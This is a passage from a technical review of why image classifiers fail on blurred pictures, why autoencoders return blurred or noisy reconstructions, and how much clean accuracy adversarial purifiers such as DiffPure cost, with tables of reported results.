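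Next, they trained the network for three more epochs, or passes through the training set. They trained the main version on an equal mix of sharp pictures and pictures with defocus blur of radius 2, 4, 6 and 8, and other versions on different mixes. The table gives the results for five kinds of test picture.

| Extra training on | Sharp | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
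|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.88% | 81.48% | 60.97% | 69.02% | 83.32% |
| Sharp and radius 4 | 91.36% | 89.84% | 66.90% | 73.18% | 81.09% |
| Sharp and radius 2, 4, 6, 8 | 90.59% | 89.44% | 87.01% | 80.78% | 80.66% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.56% | 87.79% | 82.36% | 88.84% | 88.52% |
| Radius 8 only | 16.10% | 67.03% | 88.43% | 60.52% | 28.02% |

The main mix recovered 26 of the 30 points lost at radius 8 and lowered accuracy on sharp pictures by only 0.3 points. The architecture was unchanged, so it can't have prevented the original network from classifying the blurred ones. Most of the necessary information must also have survived the blur.

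The last row is the clearest evidence that accuracy falls because the test pictures differ from the training pictures. After three epochs of training only on pictures with radius-8 blur, the network classified such pictures almost as well as the original network had classified sharp ones. It scored only 16.10% on sharp pictures, even though they contain more information.

In the same row, the best score on radius-8 pictures, 88.43%, is 2.5 points below the original score on sharp ones. Information lost to blur can account for at most those 2.5 points, assuming that longer training on blurred pictures could only have narrowed the gap.

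Deblurring results support a similar conclusion. Vasiljevic and colleagues ran a deblurring program on a smaller set of pictures with radius-8 blur and gave it the exact blur kernel. This raised the original VGG-16's score from 61.57% to 87.00%. The retrained network scored 87.15% on the blurred pictures, without needing the kernel or the four minutes per picture that deblurring took.

Training on one type of blur does not always help with others. Camera-shake training raised accuracy on every blur in the table, probably because its random paths cover many directions and lengths. Defocus training raised accuracy on camera shake but lowered it by almost 3 points on horizontal motion. Defocus removes fine detail equally in all directions, whereas horizontal motion removes it in only one.

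### Confidence and inner layers

The original VGG-16 was less confident on blurred pictures than on sharp ones. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured this with entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability the network gives each of the 1,000 classes. Entropy is 0 when one class gets all the probability and 6.9 when every class is equally probable. The average was 1.18 on sharp pictures and 3.80 at radius 8. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, these averages correspond to choosing among about 3 and 45 equally likely classes. After training on the main mix, the average at radius 8 was 1.66, or about 5 classes.

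A system could ask for another photograph when its confidence is low. But a bad prediction made with low confidence can still reduce accuracy when it is combined with others. Enlarging a picture also enlarges its blur, and at 512 pixels the original network scored 22.52% on radius-8 pictures. When Vasiljevic and colleagues averaged its log-probabilities from the 256-pixel and 512-pixel versions, accuracy was 51.40%, almost 10 points lower than with the 256-pixel version alone.

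They also compared the network's responses at five depths to a sharp and a blurred copy of one picture. In the original network, the responses differed at every depth. In the retrained network, they still differed in the early layers but were similar in the last. Training had taught the later layers to reach the same description of the object from different inputs, rather than teaching the network to undo the blur at the start.

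The effect isn't limited to VGG-16, which is an old network. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that extra training on blurred pictures also raises a vision transformer's accuracy on new blurred pictures. Training worked best with the strongest of the three blur strengths tested.

### Learning with blur from the start

Jang and Tong included blur from the start of training. They trained eight convolutional networks in three ways: on sharp pictures only, with weak blur, and with strong blur. Weak-blur training left 69% of the pictures sharp and blurred the rest, to match how often people see objects out of focus in everyday tasks. In strong-blur training, σ was 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels with equal probability, on pictures 224 pixels wide.

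Training on strongly blurred pictures made the networks respond most to coarser patterns. It also made them favor shape more when shape and texture conflicted, as in the picture of the cat with elephant skin. They chose the shape over 60% of the time, far more often than the networks trained on sharp pictures but still less often than people.

A similar study, *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, found little or no improvement in recognising overall shape. The amount of blur may explain part of the disagreement, since the preference for shape rose only slightly in Jang and Tong's weak-blur networks. Both studies support mixing sharp and blurred pictures throughout training. In *Does training with blurred images*, mixed training gave the widest tolerance of blur, while starting with blurred pictures and then switching to sharp ones brought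 little benefit.

Jang and Tong's main interest was human vision. Only the centre of our gaze is sharp, so people get practice with blurred objects all the time. The blur-trained networks predicted activity in the early visual areas of human and monkey brains better than the standard networks did, even when the monkeys saw only clear pictures. There was no difference in two higher areas of the monkey brain.

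This suggests that people may have beaten networks on blurred pictures in the 2018 comparison because only the people had practice with blur. The evidence is indirect, because a network can resemble the brain more closely without having learned as the brain does.

Reconstructions can contain both blur and noise, so it matters for purification whether training on blur also helps with noise. The results conflict. Jang and Tong's networks trained on strong blur were much more robust to every kind of pixel noise tested, and to other kinds of blur, though not to fog, snow or low contrast. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), which varies the blur on a schedule during training, also reports fewer errors on most of 15 kinds of damage, none of them Gaussian blur. In the 2026 transformer study, however, training on either blur or noise made almost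 no difference to accuracy on pictures with the other.

The timing of the blur may explain this difference. Both studies that found wider benefits trained networks from scratch, whereas the transformer was trained first on sharp pictures and then on 10,000 damaged ones. Brief extra training may adapt a network to one kind of damage without replacing the features it depends on.

Blur training gave only slight protection against attackers. Under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.001, networks trained on strong blur scored 19.6% and standard networks scored 13.6%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about a thirtieth of the limit in the CARSO tests.

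### Where architecture makes a difference

One weakness comes from the design of many convolutional networks. They shrink their feature maps from layer to layer, often by keeping only every second position. If a row of values runs 0, 100, 0, 100, this keeps either all the zeros or all the hundreds, depending on where the row starts. A fine stripe pattern thus becomes evenly dark or evenly bright, and moving the picture by one pixel switches between the two. Engineers call this aliasing. The standard remedy is to average neighbouring values before dropping any positions, which in this example gives 50 throughout, wherever the row starts.

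Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, built this averaging into several common designs. The altered networks were more accurate on ImageNet, more stable when the picture shifted, and more robust to image damage. So a small blur inside the network can help, as long as the network trains with it.

Researchers disagree about how much anti-aliasing helps. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that, in tests of Zhang's networks, anti-aliasing had a relatively small effect on sensitivity to shifts. The networks were stable on pictures like those in the training set, but on unusual pictures, a one-pixel shift still changed the top answer up to 20% of the time. Even the networks' ability to ignore small shifts, which the architecture was supposed to provide, depended largely on the training pictures.

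Anti-aliasing probably helps more with reconstruction noise than with blur. A blurred picture has little fine detail left to cause aliasing. But two purified copies of an image may place the same edge a pixel apart, and a network sensitive to small shifts could label them differently.

Comparisons of convolutional networks with transformers are informative only if both are trained the same way. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues made such a comparison in 2021 between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. The two were equally robust to adversarial attacks, but the transformer did better on ImageNet-C. Further experiments traced this advantage to self-attention, the operation that lets each patch of the picture draw on all the others. ImageNet-C covers much more than blur, so the advantage on blurred pictures could be larger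 or smaller.

Newer evidence on blur itself is mixed. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, accuracy on the cell images fell most steeply for the transformers, although they remained the most accurate models. The comparison includes large pretrained models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a study of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, in which the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

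Architecture can also determine how much a network gains from blur training. Jang and Tong compared a shallow network with a deeper version of it, and the deeper one benefited much more. Three transformers also became more robust overall after the same blur training.

### How much each explanation accounts for

The VGG-16 study allows a rough comparison because Vasiljevic and colleagues also tested a ResNet trained only on sharp pictures. Radius-8 blur lowered accuracy by 29.9 points for VGG-16 and 26.8 for the ResNet, so the drop was about 3 points smaller with the newer architecture. Retraining VGG-16 reduced its drop to 3.6 points, an improvement of about 26. For this blur, changing the training pictures therefore helped roughly eight times as much as changing the architecture. The ratio is approximate because the ResNet test cropped the pictures differently.

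Schneider and colleagues' results across all kinds of damage support the same conclusion. Adding billions of training pictures lowered the ResNeXt's error score by about 15 points with the architecture held fixed, while replacing batch normalisation in ResNet-50 lowered its score by about 4.

Other pairs of architectures could differ by more, and top-5 accuracy requires only that the correct label be among a network's five best guesses. Some tasks also depend more on the detail that blur destroys. When Vasiljevic and colleagues had a network outline the objects in a picture pixel by pixel, radius-8 blur reduced its score from 70.0 to 23.1. Retraining raised the score only to 43.0, recovering less than half of the loss.

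For ordinary classification, though, poor accuracy on blurred pictures is mostly typical of networks trained only on sharp pictures, rather than of convolutional architectures in general. Training on ordinary blur still may not prepare a classifier for a purifier's reconstructions. Training on defocus blur made VGG-16 worse at classifying pictures with motion blur, and a purifier's blur differs from both.

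## Why do autoencoders return blurred and noisy images?

An autoencoder's code is too small to record every detail, so each code stands for many slightly different images. The usual training losses are lowest when the decoder returns the average of those images, and an average of sharp images is usually blurred. Other losses give sharper reconstructions, but some of the detail was not in the original image. The way some decoders enlarge the image also adds a checkerboard pattern.

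### Why the average scores best

A loss is the number that training minimises. A common loss for autoencoders is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels of the original and the reconstruction.

Suppose two images are equally probable given the code and differ only in the position of an edge. The pixel between the two positions is 0 (black) in one image and 1 (white) in the other. If the decoder outputs the value g for this pixel, the expected squared error is

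½g² + ½(1 − g)² = ¼ + (g − ½)².

The expected error is lowest at g = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A decoder that draws one of the two images at random is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its expected error is 0.5. The grey pixel therefore has half the expected error of a sharp answer, even though it appears in neither image.

The same holds for whole images. Let z be the code, x an image compatible with it, and μ the average of all such images, weighted by their probability given z. For any output g,

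E‖x − g‖² = E‖x − μ‖² + ‖μ − g‖².

The decoder's output affects only the last term, which is zero when g = μ, the average called the conditional mean. The remaining error is the sum of the pixels' variances among the compatible images. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (Zhao, Song and Ermon, 2017) proves this result and illustrates it with a VAE that compresses handwritten digits to two numbers. The digits were fuzzy at codes where the compatible images varied a lot, and mostly clear where they varied little.

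Uncertainty about position acts like a blur kernel. If an edge from 0 to 100 is equally likely to lie at any of three neighbouring positions, the average row of pixels is 0, 33, 67, 100, which is what a three-pixel blur would produce. But the uncertainty differs from place to place, so no single kernel reproduces a decoder's blur.

Many autoencoders use pixel-wise binary cross-entropy instead, including the purifier in the CARSO paper. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and an output g, this loss is

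−x ln g − (1 − x) ln(1 − g).

Expected binary cross-entropy is also lowest when g is the average of x. In the edge example, g = 0.5 gives an expected loss of 0.69 and g = 0.9 gives 1.20. An output of exactly 0 or 1 is wrong half the time, and the loss is then infinite. Absolute error doesn't favour a sharp edge either, because every output from 0 to 1 has the same expected error of 0.5.

Training with cross-entropy can also produce noise. Each output can be read as the probability that a pixel is white. Randomly setting each pixel to white or black with that probability, independently of the others, ignores how neighbouring pixels depend on each other, and Zhao and colleagues show that the resulting images are excessively noisy. Using the probabilities themselves as pixel values avoids this noise but gives the blurred average.

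An older explanation attributes the blur to maximum likelihood, the statistical principle behind VAE training. It penalises a model heavily for treating real images as improbable but only lightly for allowing unrealistic ones, such as blurred images. Zhao and colleagues reject this explanation. They trained a chain of VAEs in which each step adds information to the code and refines the previous attempt. The chain generated sharp pictures of bedrooms with squared error as its only reconstruction loss. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) calls the source of the blur "not easy to identify", but it also considers averaging the likely cause.

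### What the code leaves out

Compression makes it impossible for every detailed photograph to have its own code, so the decoder averages the images that share one. In one typical VAE, the code has 256 numbers. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, 48 times as many. At 256 by 256 pixels, it has 768 times as many values as the code.

*Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation* (2025) identifies the total count of numbers in the code as the main limit on reconstruction. Quality also depends on whether the code is continuous or discrete, meaning that its entries come from a fixed list. In a comparison in *Frequency Autoregressive Image Generation with Continuous Tokens* (2025), discrete codes lost much of the fine detail in faces. A continuous code that shrank each side of the image 16-fold still gave better reconstructions than a discrete code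 that shrank it only 8-fold. According to *VTBench* (2025), discrete codes often degrade textures, facial features, edges and small objects first.

The code also depends on what the encoder learned. Some recent autoencoders use a large pretrained vision model as the encoder and leave its weights unchanged. *VFM-VAE* (2025) points out that such models learn to recognise what an image contains and produce spatially coarse feature maps, which makes fine detail hard for a standard decoder to recover. CARSO's purifier could have a similar problem, since it reconstructs images from a classifier's activations, but it uses layers throughout the classifier, and the early ones usually keep more detail.

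### The price of detail in a VAE

The penalty in VAE training also limits how much information the code carries. With a Gaussian model of the pixels, the total loss is

‖x − g‖² / (2s²) + D,

where D is the penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the encoder's distribution from the standard normal. The constant s is the assumed standard deviation of each pixel around the decoder's output. A large s makes reconstruction errors count for less and the divergence penalty count for relatively more.

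In the edge example, recording which of two equally probable positions is correct takes one bit, which adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the average divergence. With s² = ½, the first term is the plain squared error, and knowing the position lowers it by 0.25 for each pixel affected. If only one pixel is affected, this reduction is smaller than the increase in divergence, so the total loss is lower when the code omits the position and the decoder outputs grey. If three pixels are affected, the reduction is 0.75, just enough to make recording the position worthwhile. With s = 0.1, the reduction would be 12.5 for a single pixel. A large assumed variance therefore removes small details from the code even when the code has room for them.

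Choosing the code at random adds to the uncertainty. If the encoder's distributions for two images overlap, the decoder can receive the same code for both, and its best output is again an average. Narrower distributions overlap less but increase the divergence.

Measurements of pixel variance support the averaging explanation. If a decoder returns the conditional mean, the variance missing from its reconstructions should equal its squared error. In the edge example, the original pixel has a variance of 0.25, the constant grey output has zero variance, and the squared error is 0.25. *Variance Loss in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) compares the two quantities across many architectures and datasets and finds them close to equal.

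CARSO's training starts without the divergence penalty and gradually raises it, which makes it easier for the purifier to learn meaningful reconstructions early on. The full penalty still applies by the end of training.

### Little weight on fine detail

Squared error penalizes the loss of fine patterns less than the loss of coarse ones, even though it weights every pixel equally, because fine patterns in natural images are much fainter. A pattern's power, or squared contrast, falls roughly as 1/f², where f is its frequency. Stripes that repeat every four pixels therefore have about 16% of the power of stripes that repeat every ten. Deleting the four-pixel stripes adds only about as much squared error as reducing the contrast of the ten-pixel stripes by 40%.

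*Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (Bredell, Flouris and colleagues, 2023) concludes that training tolerates blur because low frequencies dominate the loss. However, blur barely changes the lowest frequencies. With a Gaussian blur of σ = 2, stripes that repeat every 10 pixels contribute about twice as much error as stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, and about twelve times as much as stripes that repeat every 50. Most of the error in this case is at middle frequencies, but the finest detail still has little influence on the loss.

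Decoders probably learn fine detail late for the same reason. Training changes the weights most where that reduces the loss fastest, so the decoder learns broad shapes and colours first. Wang and colleagues found that classifiers learn in the same order.

To give blur errors more weight, Bredell and colleagues train a small extra network to estimate, from the code, the blur kernel that best turns the original into the reconstruction. They then multiply the error at each frequency by

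T / (T² + C),

where T is the share of contrast that the kernel preserves and C is a small constant, 0.025 in their main tests. (This is the formula for a symmetric kernel such as a Gaussian.) A frequency that keeps all its contrast gets a weight of about 1, and one that keeps 45% gets about 2. The weight peaks at 3.2, where 16% survives. Below that it falls again, because C prevents extreme weights where almost nothing is left. The new loss takes over after 10 epochs of ordinary training on face photographs, once the reconstructions are recognisable as blurred versions of the originals.

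The table compares losses on CIFAR-10 and on two sets of faces, CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels and CelebA-HQ at 256 by 256. PSNR measures squared error on a logarithmic scale in decibels, and higher is better. LPIPS measures how much the features that a pretrained network extracts differ between the original and the reconstruction, and lower is better.

| Training loss | CelebA PSNR | CelebA LPIPS | CelebA-HQ PSNR | CelebA-HQ LPIPS | CIFAR-10 PSNR | CIFAR-10 LPIPS |
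|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 22.51 | 0.166 | 19.37 | 0.537 | 20.43 | 0.216 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.95 | 0.148 | 20.54 | 0.492 | 20.17 | 0.228 |
| Blur-weighted | 23.21 | 0.125 | 20.17 | 0.487 | 20.70 | 0.130 |
| VGG features | 17.64 | 0.093 | 11.61 | 0.494 | – | – |

Compared with training on squared error, the blur-weighted loss raised PSNR on CelebA by 0.7 decibels, which corresponds to about 15% less squared error, and lowered LPIPS by 24%. On CIFAR-10, the dataset closest to the purification tests, squared error fell by only about 6%, but LPIPS fell by 40%. On the larger faces, however, cross-entropy gave a better PSNR. The blur-weighted loss showed the same advantage on CelebA with a second VAE design, so the result is less likely to depend on one architecture.

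A weighted squared error reduces blur even though the best output for a given code is still the conditional mean, as long as no weight is zero. The weights can change which details the encoder puts into the code and how quickly the decoder learns to use them. Bredell and colleagues found that some blur remained at the end of training, and they attribute it to the limited code.

### Checkerboard patterns

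Decoders build an image by enlarging a small grid of features in several steps. Many do this with transposed convolution, also called deconvolution, in which each value in the small grid adds a weighted patch to the larger one. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* how these patches can overlap unevenly.

If each value in a row adds a patch three pixels wide to the output, and the patches start two pixels apart, neighbouring patches overlap by one pixel. Away from the ends, every second output pixel then receives two contributions and the others receive one, so with equal weights a flat grey row becomes alternating light and dark pixels. In two dimensions the overlaps multiply, and some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others.

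Training could find weights that cancel the pattern, but it rarely does so completely. The pattern is weaker when the patch width is a multiple of the spacing, because the patches then overlap evenly. Odena and colleagues removed the pattern by copying each value into the new positions around it to enlarge the grid, then applying an ordinary convolution.

They also found the checkerboard in images from untrained networks with random weights, so the architecture alone can produce it. CARSO's decoder has six deconvolutional layers and may produce similar patterns, depending on its patch widths and spacing. Because the pattern follows the pixel grid, it would tend to recur in the same places in every draw.

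### Sharp or accurate

The VGG row in the table shows results for a loss that compares features from a pretrained VGG network instead of pixels. On the small faces, this loss had the best LPIPS and by far the worst PSNR. Bredell and colleagues saw obvious artefacts in images that scored well on measures like LPIPS. LPIPS is also somewhat biased towards this loss, because both compare network features.

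Some conflict between accuracy and realism is unavoidable. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) define distortion as the average difference between a reconstruction and its original, and perceptual quality as how closely the distribution of reconstructions matches that of real images, whether or not each reconstruction matches its original. They prove that, when the input doesn't determine the original, the best achievable perceptual quality can only stay the same or get worse as the allowed distortion shrinks. This holds for any measure of distortion, including comparisons of network features.

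They also show that perfect realism requires at most twice the smallest possible expected squared error. A decoder can achieve it by drawing one image at random from those compatible with the code, according to their probabilities. Given the code, the original and the drawn image are independent samples from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the variance, and the variance is the smallest possible error. In the edge example, the smallest possible error is 0.25 and the error of a random draw is 0.5.

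Intermediate choices are possible. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) works out the whole curve for squared error, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives as

D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))².

P is the distance between the distributions of reconstructions and real images. D* is the smallest possible error, and P* is the distance for the conditional mean, which achieves that error. In the edge example, D* = 0.25 and P* = 0.5. Halving the distance to 0.25 raises the error to 0.3125, which a decoder can reach by returning 0.25 or 0.75 at random. This first half of the improvement in realism adds only a quarter of the error that full realism would add.

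An adversarial loss moves a decoder along this curve. The loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell reconstructions from real images while the decoder learns to make that harder. A grey pixel in the middle of a sharp edge would help the discriminator identify a reconstruction, so the decoder learns to output black or white and sometimes puts the edge in the wrong place. Blau and Michaeli trained networks to remove noise from handwritten digits, with different weights on the adversarial loss. As the weight rose, the results gradually became sharper and less accurate.

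A diffusion decoder produces sharp images through a series of denoising steps guided by the code. Each step can still use a prediction trained with squared error, but that prediction averages only the images compatible with both the code and the current noisy image. As the noise decreases, fewer images remain compatible, so the average becomes sharper. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts this process with an ordinary squared-error decoder, whose single prediction lies between the possible images. The diffusion decoder's random noise determines where an uncertain edge ends up, so the edge can move from one draw to the next.

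Diffusion decoders are hard to combine with a VAE's divergence penalty. *Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) reports experiments in which models with these decoders failed once the penalty was added, even with a very small weight. Zhao and colleagues' analysis suggests a possible reason. A decoder powerful enough to generate realistic images by itself can ignore the code, which reduces the penalty to zero. Used as a purifier, such a model would return realistic images unrelated to the input.

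*On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) considers classification error alongside distortion and perceptual difference, and proves that the three can't all be minimized at once.

### Current autoencoders

Recent results show why a sharp reconstruction isn't necessarily faithful. The next table gives figures from *DecQ* (2026) for images of 256 by 256 pixels. rFID measures realism by comparing the overall feature statistics of reconstructions and originals, without matching each reconstruction to its own original. A lower rFID is better. The last column converts PSNR into an approximate typical error per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

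| Autoencoder | rFID | PSNR | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA-VAE | 0.28 | 27.96 | 10 |
| SD-VAE | 0.61 | 26.90 | 12 |
| SVG | 0.65 | 23.89 | 16 |
| DecQ | 0.47 | 22.76 | 19 |
| RAE | 0.69 | 19.13 | 28 |

SD-VAE, the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and RAE, which uses a frozen vision model as its encoder, have similar rFID scores, but RAE's squared error is about six times as large. DecQ, which adds detail from the vision model's intermediate layers to RAE, improves on RAE by both measures. VA-VAE also beats SD-VAE by both. The trade-off between realism and accuracy limits what a decoder can do with a given code, so an autoencoder with a more informative code can produce images that are both more realistic and more accurate.

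Choosing better entries from an existing code can also help. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) changes how twelve autoencoders with discrete codes select their entries. The rFID fell by 11 to 42% for eleven of them and rose by 10% for one. With features from DINOv2 instead, only four of the eleven autoencoders tested this way improved. A realism score therefore depends on the network that supplies the features, and a good score doesn't guarantee that a different classifier will handle the reconstructions well.

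Image-wide scores can miss small but important errors, so *RoAR-VAE* (2026) also measures how accurately text can be recognised in the reconstructions, with a separate score for small text.

### Architecture or training loss?

Some of these causes belong to the architecture and others to the training loss, and the remedies differ accordingly.

| Cause | Where it belongs | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
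| Small or coarse code | Architecture | A larger code, or features from earlier layers |
| Averaging over compatible images | Training loss | An adversarial loss, or a diffusion decoder |
| Divergence penalty and large assumed pixel variance | Training loss | A smaller assumed variance |
| Little weight on fine detail | Training loss | Extra weight on blurred frequencies |
| Checkerboard pattern | Architecture | Enlarging first, then convolving |

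Blur requires both a code that holds limited information and a loss that favours averages. Zhao and colleagues got sharper images by adding information to the code while keeping squared error as the loss. Blau and Michaeli kept the noisy inputs the same and got sharper images by changing the loss. Blur is therefore typical of autoencoders with small codes and pixel-wise losses, but other autoencoders can avoid it.

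Enlarging the code is riskier in a purifier, which relies on compression to remove the adversarial perturbation. A code large enough to preserve every strand of fur could also preserve the attacker's changes. Changing the loss avoids that problem, but a sharper decoder may then generate fur that belongs to a different animal.

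## What does classifying reconstructions cost in accuracy?

Purifying each image once before classification can lower clean accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The loss is smallest for handwritten digits and largest when there are many similar classes, because purifiers tend to blur or replace the details that distinguish those classes. The loss also depends on the purifier, but some purifiers that lower clean accuracy only slightly hardly remove the attack.

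### The first purifiers

MagNet (2017) used autoencoders to purify images. Defense-GAN (2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose decoder learns from a discriminator instead of a pixel-wise loss. PuVAE and Defense-VAE later used variational autoencoders for the same purpose.

*Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2022) compared MagNet and Defense-GAN with a denoising autoencoder, which is trained to recover clean images from copies with added random noise. The table gives the results on clean images. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

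| Test set | Purifier | Accuracy without purifier | Accuracy with purifier | Clean cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Denoising autoencoder | 97.4% | 97.3% | 0.1 |
| MNIST | Defense-GAN | 97.4% | 96.9% | 0.5 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 97.4% | 95.0% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoising autoencoder | 95.4% | 79.0% | 16.4 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 selected pictures | Denoising autoencoder | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 |

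The measured drop in ImageNet accuracy is probably an underestimate, because the test counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the classifier's ten best guesses. A classifier that mistook one breed of terrier for another would usually still be marked correct.

On CIFAR-10, random changes to the pixels lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 95.4% to 94.0%. The autoencoder, which is meant to remove noise, lowered accuracy much more than this mild noise did. Kalaria and colleagues explain that the autoencoder blurs some features of the image as if they were noise. In their example, the classifier labels an attacked picture of an aeroplane "truck" without purification and "ship" with it.

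The training task is a more likely cause of this blur than a small code. The amount of noise varied from picture to picture, so the network often couldn't distinguish faint texture from noise, and squared error favors a compromise between keeping the texture and removing it. A small code can't explain the blur because the layer sizes imply that the autoencoder's innermost feature maps hold 16,384 numbers for each CIFAR-10 picture, more than five times as many as the picture itself.

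Kalaria and colleagues reduced the accuracy loss by adjusting the input instead of replacing it with the reconstruction. Their program changes the input in small steps to shrink the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. In the better versions, it stops once the difference is no larger than the average for clean training pictures, so many clean inputs stay unchanged. The best version scored 90.8% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, which cuts the loss from 16.4 percentage points to 4.6. On ImageNet, the simplest version scored about 94%, slightly below direct reconstruction.

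### How much noise DiffPure adds

Most recent work on purification uses diffusion models and builds on DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure first mixes the input with random noise:

noisy image = √α × image + √(1 − α) × noise.

The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every colour value. A setting called the diffusion time, t*, determines α, which falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises from 0 to 1. At t* = 0.1, the diffusion model removes the noise in about 100 steps.

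The noise level relative to the image is √(1/α − 1). With the usual noise schedule and pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, this gives a standard deviation of about 43 brightness steps at t* = 0.1, the main setting for CIFAR-10, and about 66 at t* = 0.15, the setting for ImageNet. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps adds a pattern about a fifth as strong as the CIFAR-10 noise.

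Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike, which is why the perturbation matters less after this step. They also prove that, with high probability,

‖purified − clean‖ ≤ ‖perturbation‖ + C₁√(1/α − 1) + ½C₂ ln(1/α),

where C₁ depends mainly on the number of pixels and C₂ on the size of the denoiser's corrections. The last two terms grow with the noise. This is only an upper limit, and a loose one, because it ignores how much of the noise the denoiser successfully removes.

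The measured accuracy shows the same trade-off. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 classifier scored 91.03% on clean images after purification at t* = 0.075 and 89.02% at t* = 0.1. A classifier of the same design scored 94.78% without a purifier in Chen and Lu's *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), so purification lowers clean accuracy by roughly 4 points at t* = 0.075 and 6 points at t* = 0.1. As Nie and colleagues raised t*, clean accuracy kept falling, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

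On ImageNet, DiffPure's clean accuracy was 67.79% with ResNet-50, 71.16% with WideResNet-50-2 and 73.63% with the transformer DeiT-S. The ResNet-50 in the ImageNet-C tests scored 76.1% on sharp pictures, so DiffPure lowered that network's accuracy by about 8 points if both studies used the same version.

Part of the accuracy loss comes from randomness during denoising. DiffPure adds a little fresh noise at each denoising step. When Nie and colleagues made denoising deterministic, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.02% to 90.79%, but the defence became much weaker.

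### A low cost can mean that the attack survives

Nie and colleagues also compared DiffPure with a VAE and a GAN on CelebA-HQ, the set of face photographs. One classifier detected eyeglasses and another detected smiles. A GAN has no encoder of its own, so the program has to find a code for each face. It can search for the code whose image best matches the input, get a code from an added encoder, or start the search from that encoder's code.

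| Purifier | Eyeglasses, clean accuracy | Smiling, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.43% | 93.55% |
| GAN, encoder and search | 99.37% | 93.68% |
| GAN, search only | 97.76% | 93.49% |
| GAN, encoder only | 93.95% | 90.55% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.4 | 93.87% | 89.78% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.5 | 93.77% | 87.62% |

The VAE and the GAN with both encoder and search had the best clean accuracy. But accuracy with the VAE fell to 0% on both tasks under an attack that took the purifier into account, probably because the VAE reproduced its input so closely that it kept the perturbation too. DiffPure removed much more of the attack, but its clean accuracy was about 4 to 6 points lower than the VAE's.

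Raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 barely changed accuracy on eyeglasses but lowered accuracy on smiling by 2.2 points. At t* = 0.5 the noisy picture keeps about 28% of its original contrast, so the model has to fill in much of the face from what it has learned about faces in general. Glasses have large, dark outlines that can remain visible through the noise, whereas a slight smile depends on small changes around the mouth.

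### Why digits hide the cost

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how noise can change an image's class, using data with two peaks, one for each class. Strong noise can move a point from one peak so close to the other that denoising takes it to the wrong peak.

A simple calculation shows when this is likely. Suppose only two images are possible, both equally probable, and let D be the distance between them, the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences. After noise of standard deviation σ, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

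Φ(−D / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table applies this to DiffPure's two noise levels.

| Difference between the two images | D | Wrong at t* = 0.1 | Wrong at t* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 values differ by 255 steps | 806 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1,000 values differ by 20 steps | 632 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 100 values differ by 20 steps | 200 | 1% | 7% |
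| 10 values differ by 20 steps | 63 | 23% | 32% |

A purifier that picks one of the two images at random, according to their probabilities, can be wrong up to twice as often.

The denoising autoencoder lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on MNIST and 16.4 points on CIFAR-10. Image size doesn't explain the difference, because CIFAR-10 pictures are only slightly larger, 32 pixels wide instead of 28. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, and the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 change many pixels by nearly the full brightness range, so the digits stay readable under strong noise or moderate blur.

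Text in a photograph can match the first or last row of the table, depending on its contrast. The bar that turns a small "c" into an "e" may cover only three or four pixels, which is about ten colour values. In black print on white paper, the bar matches the first row. If it is only 20 steps darker than its background, it matches the last row, and the purifier may return the wrong letter.

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10's but belong to 100 classes instead of 10, so comparing the two sets shows what happens when the number of classes grows. Chen and Lu tested DiffPure on both sets, along with DISCO and MAEP, two purifiers trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones. Their classifier was a WideResNet-28-10 for the two CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

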